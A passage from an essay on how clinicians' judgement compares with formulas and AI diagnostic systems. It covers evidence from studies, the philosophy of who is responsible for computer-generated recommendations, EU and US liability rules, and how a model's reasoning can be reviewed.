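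Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas, the broken leg. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, someone who knows he has broken his leg would be right to overrule it. Such exceptions exist, but people too often think they have found one. According to *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, formulas outperform even experts who have seen the statistical results, apparently because the experts trust their own judgement too much.

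### Patients who look the same on paper

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, devised a way to test how often doctors have information that a formula lacks. They applied it to patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding from the stomach or bowel.

Doctors can assess patients with upper gastrointestinal bleeding using the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a checklist that converts nine findings into a number from 0 to 23. If two patients have the same nine findings, any algorithm that uses only those findings must treat them alike. If doctors in such pairs tend to admit the patient who later needs treatment and send the other home, they must be using other information, such as how the patient looks.

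Alur and colleagues had records of 3,617 patients from three hospitals. The doctors had admitted 86% of them, although only about 42% of all the patients went on to have an outcome that would justify admission: urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 7 would have been right for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, but it would have missed more than a quarter of the patients with bad outcomes, whereas the doctors missed about 1%. A fairer comparison is with a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1, which would have missed about 2% and admitted slightly fewer patients than the doctors did.

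The researchers sorted 2,893 of the patients by their nine findings, which produced 669 groups. Within some groups, the doctors' decisions seemed to carry information beyond those findings, but the evidence was only suggestive because most groups contained just a few people.

To get larger groups, Alur and colleagues used a weaker standard. They called a group of patients indistinguishable to a class of algorithms if no algorithm in that class could do much to separate those who would have a bad outcome from those who wouldn't. In symbols, a group S meets the standard if, for every algorithm f in the class,

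|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the patient's findings, Y is the outcome, and α is a small number. Cov is the covariance, which is close to zero when the algorithm's predictions have no linear relationship with the outcomes. The researchers chose a class of simple decision trees, with at most three questions in a row, and got only seven groups. Among 724 patients they had set aside, the doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within the groups, even though the trees could do little more to tell patients in the same group apart.

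Alur and colleagues claim in their abstract to have strong evidence that doctors provide information "which could not be replicated by any predictive algorithm". Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because a doctor who does better than every three-question tree may know something that isn't among the nine findings, or she may be combining the same findings in a more complicated way, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Adding the doctors' decisions also reduced the average squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, and the difference was not statistically significant.

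Even if the doctors had extra information, an algorithm could also use it once someone recorded it, so the experiment is compatible with almost any view of how doctors reason.

The framework is more useful for deciding when to involve a doctor. One policy that Alur and colleagues considered would have consulted doctors about only one of the seven groups and automated 86% of decisions. It would have admitted far fewer patients unnecessarily but identified only 97.4% of those with bad outcomes, below the minimum of 99% in clinical guidelines.

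### Doctors against language models

Researchers have used language models to extend the comparison from small sets of numbers to written cases and conversations. The most careful trial is probably Tao Tu and colleagues' *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, 2025). Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and held typed consultations with either one of 20 primary care doctors or AMIE, a Google system based on a language model, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists who reviewed the consultations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures.

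Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published a more dramatic result the same year, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or the machine had to request each finding and test. A system that coordinated several roles played by a language model got 80% of the diagnoses right, while generalist doctors averaged 20%. But these cases are famously hard, and the researchers didn't allow the doctors to look anything up. No generalist works under those conditions, so the gap is better evidence of the machine's breadth of knowledge than of how doctors perform in ordinary practice.

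Peter Brodeur and colleagues used records of real emergency patients in Boston to compare one of OpenAI's o1 models with two experienced doctors at three points from arrival to admission. The model did as well as the doctors or better at each point, and its advantage was greatest on arrival, when there was least information. This is better evidence about real patients than the other trials provide. But the doctors worked from the same records as the model, so they were in much the same position as the doctor on the telephone.

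All these models are older than the ones now in use, which would presumably do at least as well on the same cases. The trials didn't involve a physical examination, and they measured the quality of a diagnosis or a typed conversation, not whether patients recovered. A model can also reach the same diagnosis as a doctor, or a better one, in an entirely different way, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using a different method from a person's.

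These studies do test part of a proposal that Marsden Blois, a physician and early specialist in medical computing, made in *Clinical Judgment and Computers* in 1980. Blois pictured a consultation as a funnel. At the wide end, when the patient arrives, almost anything might be relevant. If the woman with pneumonia had come in because her daughter thought she was "not herself", the cause could have been an infection, a stroke, a new medicine or a bereavement. The doctor asks questions and rules out possibilities until a well-defined problem remains at the narrow end, such as how severe the pneumonia is. Blois thought that computers could do well at the narrow end, but that the wide end needed a person because it required common knowledge about the world that no program had.

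Blois's reason was stronger in 1980 than it is now. MYCIN had rules only about infections, but a language model is trained on text about nearly everything people discuss, and AMIE took the patients' histories itself. It is now hard to argue that only a person can begin a consultation. But AMIE's patients were actors who had learned a scenario, so they had already done some of the narrowing by knowing which symptoms were part of the case. Blois's funnel also explains much of the earlier results. Meehl's psychologists received 11 numbers per patient, so they competed with the formula at the funnel's narrowest point, where Dawes thought people performed worst.

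### Can people report how they decided?

None of these comparisons involved asking clinicians how they reached their judgements, and there are reasons to doubt the answers clinicians give to that question.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many of these reasons in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked 52 people in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

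Nisbett and Wilson also described an older experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. They could do this by attaching a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it swinging, and many of them solved the problem within a minute. Few of them mentioned the hint when he asked how they had thought of the solution.

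According to Nisbett and Wilson, people in this position explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the cause in their own minds. In several of their experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same influences that the participants reported. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, such explanations can still be correct, but mainly when the real cause happens to be plausible.

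In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials, he used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

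These findings may not apply to doctors, for two reasons. The stockings were identical, so participants had no real reason to prefer one pair and more or less had to invent one. Little depends on choosing between strangers' faces, whereas a doctor who admits a patient may have to defend the decision the next morning. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly well what they are attending to if they think aloud as they work, but are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did it.

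The evidence about doctors is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. Luchins cites a study by Mandeep Dhami and Clare Harries of doctors' decisions to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. The researchers asked the doctors how many pieces of information they had used and in what order. According to Luchins, the results suggest that doctors are often not conscious of how they decide.

Luchins also describes a 1997 study in which Lee Green and David Mehr tried to help junior doctors decide which patients with suspected heart attacks should go to a coronary care unit. The doctors had been sending 90% of them there. Green and Mehr planned to repeatedly give the doctors a card with a formula based on seven findings, for use with a pocket calculator, and then take it away. But the doctors' decisions improved once they had heard about the card, before they received it, and stayed better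 after the researchers took it away. The doctors had evidently learned which findings to look at and didn't need to do the arithmetic.

Luchins mentions a rule that would have worked about as well:

1. If the heart tracing shows a particular abnormality, known as an ST change, admit the patient to the unit.
2. If it doesn't, but the main complaint is chest pain and there is any other abnormality among the findings, admit the patient anyway.
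3. Otherwise, don't.

Psychologists call short rules like this fast and frugal heuristics. Several other rules of this kind would also have matched the doctors' decisions, and nobody knows which one they used, if any, because Green and Mehr didn't ask them. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* suggests that clinical judgement in general may be a heuristic of this kind, which does about as well as a human brain can with limited time and information. The author isn't sure, and notes that in some areas clinicians seem to do as well as the statistical methods.

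This evidence supports the first thesis, that people can decide without an explicit procedure, fairly well. Green and Mehr's doctors made good decisions without consulting a card, and nobody had written down what they were doing. But the three steps above are also an algorithm, or very nearly one. If the doctors were running through them in a second or two, their judgement was algorithmic, whether they knew it or not.

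A doctor's sincere report that she followed no rule is weak evidence that there was none. People who doubt that clinicians' judgement follows rules usually rely on such reports. The senior doctor doesn't notice any steps when she admits the woman with pneumonia, and if asked, she would say she could simply see how ill the patient was. She may be right, but the shoppers were just as sure that position had not affected their choice of stockings, even though it had.

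## Who is responsible for a computer-generated clinical recommendation?

The doctors Green and Mehr studied may have chosen patients for coronary care by following three definite steps without noticing. Even if researchers proved this, nobody would conclude that the doctors had never been responsible for those patients. But when a computer makes a recommendation, people often think that the existence of a procedure settles who is responsible for it.

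### The argument from procedure

Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A computer only executes a procedure.
2. People wrote that procedure or chose to use it.
3. People who write or choose a procedure are responsible for the results of executing it.
4. So those people are responsible for the computer's recommendation, and the computer isn't.

Hill states this view most clearly in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, a 2018 post for *Communications of the ACM*. She objects to news stories about machines that make biased decisions, because in her view a program only "implements decisions made elsewhere". One of her examples is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Hill argues that when one offender gets a higher score than another, the difference comes from the staff of a software company, who selected certain factors, put numbers on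 them and ranked their importance, rather than from a decision by COMPAS.

Hill's main reason is that a program never makes a choice that its code doesn't determine. She discusses some apparent exceptions. A program's conditions may be too complicated for its programmers to know what it will do, but she replies that whatever it does still follows from what they wrote. Automatic share trading can have results that nobody expected, but someone decided in advance to sell a share once it had lost a certain percentage of its value. In deep learning, nobody can pick out the variables and conditions behind an output. Hill replies that the designers selected which outputs should go with which inputs, and training adjusted the numbers until the outputs matched those selections.

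Her reply about deep learning is the weakest. In the logistic unit described earlier, nobody decided that fast breathing should count more than twice as much as raised urea. If that weighting harms somebody, an investigator looking for the decision "made elsewhere" will find only a decision to let the data set the weights. A person can be responsible for that decision, much as a senior doctor can be for leaving a new colleague unsupervised, but making it is different from choosing the weighting.

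Another problem with Hill's point about code is that it may apply to people too. If nothing counts as a decision when earlier conditions determine it, the senior doctor may never decide anything either, since her brain may be just as predictable to someone who knew enough about it. We judge doctors without waiting for philosophers to settle whether that is so.

Even if the computer doesn't decide, the people who created the procedure aren't automatically responsible for its recommendations. Hill leaves open whether programmers can be responsible for the remote consequences of their code. If a hospital used CURB-65, a pneumonia score, to send home patients with heart attacks, nobody would blame the researchers who derived it.

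The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a person is at fault for a harm when her act caused it, the act was faulty because it made harm too likely, and the harm was of the sort that the act made likely. With computers, different people often meet different parts of this test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that the designer or programmer typically makes the mistake, while the user's act causes the harm. Teams also reuse code that other teams wrote for other purposes. So even if people are responsible, as the argument from procedure concludes, that argument doesn't establish which people.

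### Could the computer be responsible?

Moor disagreed with Hill's view of deciding but reached much the same view of blame. He rejected the objection that computers don't make decisions and people merely use them to do so, arguing that Americans use their president to make decisions and the president is still a decision maker. He thought computers were causally responsible for their decisions, in that they brought about the results. But he assumed that they weren't persons, wrote that "one cannot sue a computer," and denied that they were morally or legally responsible.

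Moor therefore holds that people remain responsible for asking what the computer is competent to do, how anyone has shown this, and why it would serve our goals better than a person in that situation. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. A hospital that tells a family "the model decided to discharge her" may also be attributing a human decision to a computer, if its managers chose the cut-off for discharge.

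Hill worries that the word "decide" hides the people behind the software. Moor worried that refusing to use it would stop us noticing how much control we had given away. Both could be right, and a hospital could reduce both risks by recording who set the cut-off and what testing they did.

Moor didn't think people should always be able to overrule computers. He imagined computers driving cars with far fewer deaths, and accidents soaring whenever people overrode them. There would then be a strong moral argument for preventing people from doing so. By the same reasoning, a doctor's power to overrule a model is worth having only if patients do better when she has it. Moor would never let computers decide our basic goals and values, or their priorities.

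Friedman and Kahn (1992), in *Human agency and responsible computing*, argued that computers can't be moral agents because they lack intentionality, the property by which thoughts are about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they relied on Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and gives answers that seem fluent to people outside. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

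This comes close to deriving the computer's lack of responsibility from its execution of a procedure. But many philosophers reject Searle's argument, and even if it succeeds, the machine is not to blame because it doesn't understand anything, which is also true of Watt's governor, a device that executes no program.

Friedman and Kahn's practical advice is more useful, and one can accept it without agreeing with Searle. They noticed that people are more likely to treat software as an agent if it interacts like a human being, so they recommended making it seem less human. They also preferred systems that recommend an action and leave a person free to reject it. Many clinical systems now work that way. Designers have largely ignored the advice to make software seem less human, at least in conversational medical systems like AMIE.

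Snapper was concerned with computers that make errors even though they are well designed and work properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he denied that these computers could be morally responsible, but he proposed letting courts hold them responsible in civil, not criminal, cases. Something like malpractice insurance would pay the compensation or fines. Premiums would rise for systems that made costly errors, which would give whoever paid them a reason to improve the systems.

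According to the publisher's summary of his 1997 chapter, Snapper presented this kind of responsibility as a way to spread duties more widely. He thought it would encourage clinicians to use computers, which would benefit society, and he wanted to avoid puzzles about what caused a harm and which risks people should have foreseen.

Snapper's scheme has a precedent, since courts have long heard claims against ships even though ships cannot feel remorse. But people would pay the premiums, so the scheme is a way to decide which people pay without first proving that one of them was to blame. A doctor might also check a recommendation less carefully if she knew that the computer's own insurance would cover its errors. The scheme doesn't depend on the computer following a procedure, and a country could adopt it for X-ray machines too.

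### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) posed a more serious challenge to the argument from procedure. Matthias began with how we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual gives the operator control over a machine by telling her what to expect from it, and Matthias held that nobody can justly be held responsible without control.

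Matthias thought machines that learn upset the usual way of assigning responsibility, because nobody writes the rules they learn. If a machine keeps learning while people use it, those rules also change after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for everything they do. He thought society must either stop using them, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

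Hill finds a human decision behind every output of a learned model, while Matthias finds that nobody controls what the model has learned. Both look for responsibility mainly in how the model's rule was made, and pay too little attention to the people who test the model and decide where to use it.

Matthias's medical example is a system that learns to identify lung cancer in images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. Matthias argued that the programmer couldn't justly be blamed for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limitations beforehand. An expert couldn't take responsibility by checking each result either, because the machine was meant for places that had no expert.

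This isn't a convincing example of a responsibility gap, because the designers judged that frightening a healthy patient was less bad than missing a cancer, and somebody can ask them to defend it. If that judgement was right and the hospital used the system properly, the patient was unlucky, as some patients are with any screening test. If it was wrong, the designers or the people who approved the system bear some responsibility.

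People can be responsible for how often a machine makes errors even if they can't predict any particular error. A drug company doesn't know which patients will have a bad reaction, but we expect it to find out how many do and to warn doctors. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a later chapter, also denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a responsibility gap, and adds that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem.

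Matthias's argument is stronger when nobody can measure the error rate in advance. If a model keeps learning on the ward, the model in use on Friday may differ from the one the hospital tested on Monday. But the hospital could require fixed weights and retest the model after every update. If it chooses not to, it has helped create the responsibility gap.

### The AI Clinician

A doctor still faces the difficulty when a system's weights are fixed. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) illustrates this with the AI Clinician, a system researchers at Imperial College London developed for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Patients may need fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors have traditionally aimed for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluids first and adding vasopressors if the fluids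 weren't enough. But it has gradually become clear that a single target doesn't suit everyone, and experts still disagree about the balance between the two treatments.

The AI Clinician takes 48 features from the patient's electronic record and recommends a broad range of doses of fluids and vasopressors for each four-hour period. It has no target blood pressure. It learned to avoid patient deaths from the outcomes of thousands of earlier patients, using reinforcement learning, a method that resembles Turing's rewards and punishments. Its mathematical model uses only the patient's current state, not how she reached it, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressors that goes against usual practice. When Habli and colleagues wrote, the developers had tested it only on past records, and no patient had been treated on its advice.

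Many philosophers think a person is morally responsible for an action only if she meets two conditions, which go back to Aristotle. She must control the action, unless she lost control through recklessness, and she must understand the action and its likely consequences well enough, unless her ignorance is negligent. Habli and colleagues say that a doctor meets both conditions for her final choice to accept or reject a recommendation. But she doesn't control how the software arrives at that recommendation, and she may have no way of finding out.

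The software may also lack information that the clinician has. It might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already, or rely on a blood result so strange that a doctor would suspect a laboratory error. Responsibility is also hard to assign to the software's developers and safety engineers, because they couldn't specify everything that matters in treating sepsis, and best practice changes. Habli and colleagues want to include both groups when we assess responsibility, but they conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for being responsible for the system's decisions.

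They also describe a dilemma for the doctor. If she spends time working out the best treatment herself, the software adds little, but if she accepts its advice blindly, she has even less control and understanding.

I think this dilemma is real but overstated, because doctors already rely on much that they can't check. The junior doctor who reads that her patient's urea is 8 probably couldn't explain how the laboratory's analyser works. She relies on the laboratory's testing, and she would question a result that made no sense. She could treat a software recommendation similarly if she knew how well the software performed on patients like hers and looked for the few important things it couldn't detect, such as swollen legs, which would take much less time than doing the whole assessment herself.

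But a hospital can't test the software the way a technician can test an analyser on a sample with a known urea level, because nobody knows any patient's ideal dose of vasopressor. The hospital would need trials showing that patients do better when doctors use the software. The AI Clinician had no such trials to support it in 2020, so a doctor who used it then really would have faced the dilemma.

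The doctor's workload would also matter. If the system made a recommendation for each patient every four hours, a doctor in charge of twelve patients would receive 72 a day. Even if the hospital described each one as purely advisory, she might have too little time to disagree with many of them.

### Whose decision was it?

A doctor might avoid every error that worries Habli and colleagues and still make a decision that isn't fully hers. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) explains how by separating three parts of responsibility. Accountability is about who deserves blame or punishment. Answerability is about who can explain and justify the decision. Attributability is about whose decision it was, meaning whose values it reflects. These can belong to different people, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision. A doctor who relied on opaque software may be unable to justify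 what she did and still deserve blame for relying on it.

According to Zeiser, an attributability gap occurs when software presupposes values that significantly affect a decision but that the decision-maker hasn't endorsed. One medical example is a neural network that predicts which therapy other physicians would choose for a patient with breast cancer, giving probabilities that doctors can read as recommendation scores. The physicians whose decisions it learned from had to weigh benefits against side effects, and a doctor who accepts the top-scoring therapy adopts their weighing without knowing what it was. In Zeiser's view, even a doctor who happens to share their values doesn't express them in the decision unless she knew which values the software relied on.

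Software could describe the patient and leave the choice to the doctor. For example, a model might classify a mole as potentially cancerous, and the doctor and patient could then decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Zeiser thinks this only partly solves the problem, because developers also make value judgements when they decide what to measure, whose data to collect and what counts as fair.

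The cut-off that turns an estimate into a decision is a clear case of a value judgement in the form of a number. Suppose that admission would save a patient who would otherwise die at home, and that failing to admit her is m times as bad as admitting someone who didn't need it. If her probability of dying at home is p, then on average admission is the better choice when:

p × m > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + m)

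A cut-off of 0.15 therefore makes sense if m is about 5.7, and a cut-off of 0.5 makes sense if m is 1. After its training step, the logistic unit gave the 72-year-old woman a probability of 0.30. A hospital with the lower cut-off would flag her and one with the higher cut-off wouldn't, although both would have the same estimate of her risk. On these assumptions, a hospital that adopts 0.5 because it came with the software is treating a preventable death as no worse than an unnecessary admission, though perhaps nobody there believes that. Moor wanted people to set this sort of priority for themselves.

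The gap also exists outside learned models. Using CURB-65 to decide who needs a hospital bed involves a judgement about how much risk is too much, and a junior doctor who has never thought about that judgement hasn't endorsed it either. But she can look up the table, see that the high-risk band begins at a mortality of 15%, and ask whether that is a sensible threshold for her patient.

An explicit procedure therefore does affect responsibility, because a doctor who can read the rule is in a better position to make the decision her own and to defend it. Contrary to the argument from procedure, the rule is not a reason to pass responsibility back to whoever wrote it.

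Zeiser accepts that some gaps are unavoidable, because doctors also rely on scientific studies whose authors made value judgements. How much a gap matters depends on the decision. Many patients would care whose values determined the choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one, but few would mind if their doctor hadn't endorsed every assumption behind a urea test.

### A thermostat and a nurse

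Lacking a written procedure doesn't make a machine responsible for what it does. An old-fashioned thermostat follows no written procedure, but if its metal strip sticks and a ward for premature babies becomes dangerously cold, nobody blames the thermostat. People ask who installed it, who was supposed to maintain it, and why no one noticed the cold.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis protocol calls for 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, which is 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient. A nurse can see that the patient already has too much fluid in his body, but she follows the protocol exactly and gives him the full amount, and he gets much worse. The people who wrote it share the responsibility if they forgot about such patients, but the nurse bears some of it too, because she could see the problem, she could have stopped to call a doctor, and it was her job to look after him.

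The nurse's responsibility could change even if the protocol stayed the same. If nobody had recorded the patient's weak heart and he showed no signs of it, she would be much less responsible, because she couldn't have known. If the hospital punished nurses who departed from the protocol, she would have less control, and more of the responsibility would fall on her managers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar view from Cass, who wrote in 1996 about the expert systems of the time. Cass held that an expert who uses such a system is less responsible for a bad outcome if her employer forces her to follow its advice, or if she lacks relevant information.

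A defender of the argument from procedure might reply that the nurse can depart from her protocol, whereas the computer can only execute its program. This is a better argument, but it relies on the nurse's ability to recognise a reason to stop and act on it, which she would have even if her brain turned out to be running an algorithm. Her responsibility therefore depends on her role, what she knew and what she could control. The same factors help determine who is responsible when software is involved.

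Suppose a hospital's model gives a woman with pneumonia a low probability of dying, a junior doctor sends her home, and she dies there. The model helped to cause her death in every version below, but different people are responsible in each.

| What happened | Who bears most of the responsibility | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer knew that the model underestimated the risk for older patients but didn't warn the hospital | The manufacturer | It knew about the problem and could have issued a warning |
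| Managers raised the cut-off to free some beds | The managers | They controlled the cut-off and knew what it was for |
| The doctor saw that the woman was grey and confused but relied on the number | The doctor | She knew something that the model didn't take into account, and she could have admitted her |
| Everyone had tested and used the model carefully, and the woman was one of the few patients for whom it was badly wrong | Perhaps nobody | Nobody could reasonably have known |

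More than one of these could be true at once. The philosopher John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warned that one person's responsibility doesn't exclude anyone else's. The last row is the closest to a responsibility gap, but it can happen without a computer, since careful doctors have always sent home a few patients who then died.

Even when nobody is to blame, the woman's family will want someone to explain what happened. Blaming the computer would get them nowhere and, as the Blog of the APA adds, they might not know whom to petition instead. A language model can produce a justification on request, but it has no medical licence for a regulator to suspend and no professional duty to the family, so someone at the hospital has to have the job of answering them.

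That person needn't always be the doctor who saw the patient. Arthur Kuflik, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, distinguished the ability to override a computer in a particular case from the ability to do so through periodic reviews. A bedside doctor is well placed to notice that a patient looks much worse than her score suggests, but not that the model has been underestimating the risk for older women since its last update, which might take hundreds of cases to detect. The hospital could make someone else responsible for finding such errors, and give them the data they need and the authority to switch the model off.

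### Liability in late 2026

Courts usually decide only whether anyone must pay. A doctor's liability generally depends on the standard of care. Under a test that English courts have used since 1957, a doctor isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Since 1997, judges have also been able to reject an expert opinion that doesn't stand up to logical analysis. American courts, which mostly apply state law, also compare a doctor with her competent colleagues.

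A doctor can't defend herself simply by saying that a computer recommended the treatment. She takes a legal risk if she follows an unusual recommendation from the software, and she may eventually take one by ignoring a tool if most of her colleagues come to rely on it.

Claims against the manufacturer usually depend on product liability. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to cover products already on the market by then. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

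An injured patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. In deciding whether the software was defective, a court must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from its updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

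Proving a defect in a learned model could be very difficult, but the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that a defect is likely.

These rules close much of Matthias's gap on compensation, because a manufacturer can be liable for behaviour it neither intended nor predicted. But a wrong recommendation isn't always evidence of a defect. The legal standard is the safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a diagnostic tool to be right about every patient. Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

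The directive leaves the doctor's own negligence to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to bring, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Great Britain is outside the new regime. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether the act covers software that a hospital downloads.

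Juries decide many malpractice cases in the United States, so researchers have studied how jurors might react to a doctor who used AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor received treatment advice from an AI system and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted advice to give standard care, but she gained no similar protection by rejecting advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead.

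Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran a larger set of comparisons in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Their 1,334 participants read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. The researchers varied what the AI had found but kept the radiologist's error the same. The table gives the percentage of participants who sided with the patient.

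| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality she missed. When the AI had missed it too, their judgments were not statistically different from those made when she had used no AI. This may be reasonable, because a radiologist whose software has flagged something knows that she should look again. But the same software may flag many healthy scans, and a jury sees only the case in which the warning was correct. In the brain-bleed story, jurors were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the software's warnings were false.

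The participants read short scenarios online and, unlike a real jury, did not hear witnesses or deliberate together. If real juries behave similarly, a radiologist who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit has a reason to accept warnings she believes are false. Patients might then have unnecessary scans and biopsies, and the hospital would lose some of the benefit of having a person who can disagree with the software.

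*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) treats the arrival of AI as a further reason to stop relying on negligence claims. Under a no-fault scheme, an injured patient receives compensation without having to prove that anyone was negligent. New Zealand has had such a scheme for accidents since 1974. The family of the woman with pneumonia could receive compensation without anyone first deciding whether the manufacturer, the managers or the doctor was to blame. The hospital would still have to find out what had gone wrong before using the model again.

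## What can a review of the machine's reasoning show?

Suppose the hospital wants to know why its model gave the woman who died at home such a low probability of dying. How much the hospital can find out depends on which records it kept and how the model works. One possible record is a trace, a list of the steps the system executed on her case. A trace is accurate about what the machine did, but a doctor may learn nothing about pneumonia from it. A written explanation is easier to understand, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not give the actual cause of the output.

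### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

Review worked unusually well for MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on antibiotics. Each of its rules gave a set of conditions and a conclusion. One rule was roughly this: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that they are *Bacteroides*.

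To identify the bacteria, MYCIN worked backwards, looking first for rules with a conclusion about their identity and then for the facts those rules needed. If it had no other way to establish a fact, it asked the doctor. She could type WHY instead of answering, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. If she typed WHY again, it would display the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. She could also type HOW to see the rules that had led to a conclusion.

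A doctor who doubted that her patient had *Bacteroides* could therefore ask HOW, find the rule above, and object that the bacteria had come from an infected drip. Moor saw this as a way to check the program's competence without knowing its overall record. The explanations were also faithful, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it executed.

The weakness was that MYCIN's rules didn't include the reasons for them. William Clancey, who worked on the project, pointed this out in 1983 using a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently discolour growing teeth, but MYCIN didn't contain that fact, so asking WHY repeatedly would never reveal it. A doctor whose young patient had a deadly infection might sensibly decide to risk discolouring the teeth. The trace would show her which rule she was breaking, but not the harm it was meant to prevent.

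### The asthma rule

Reading a model's rules can also reveal a mistake nobody was looking for. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules produced a strange one, that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

Rich Caruana and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that this was a real pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to choose which patients to send home would have put those with asthma in great danger. The network was trained on the same records and might well have learned the same pattern. The researchers decided not to use it on patients, partly because they couldn't tell what else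 it had learned.

This case is somewhat weaker evidence that medical models must be readable than people often suggest. The rule was correct about who died under the hospital's usual care, and became dangerous only if someone used it to change that care. A researcher could also have found the pattern in the network without reading its weights, by giving it pairs of patients who differed only in whether they had asthma. But she would have had to suspect asthma first, while a list of readable rules let doctors notice the problem without already suspecting it.

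### A trace of the arithmetic

A neural network's arithmetic is much less informative. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) describes such systems as opaque because people can't survey them. If the program stopped at an arbitrary point, nobody could explain its current state, work out how it got there or predict what it would do next.

Parts of the trace can still be very useful, especially the record of the inputs. American laboratories usually report urea as nitrogen in milligrams per decilitre, and a normal result of 14 mg/dL is about 5 mmol/L. If the software treats the 14 as mmol/L, the patient's urea will appear high, and the estimate will be wrong even if every later step is correct. A reviewer could find the mistake from one line of the log without understanding the network.

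The hospital should also record which version of the model it used and what cut-off it applied. For a language model, it would also need to record the full prompt and the settings that control how the model chooses words, since the same question can produce different recommendations.

### Scores for each input

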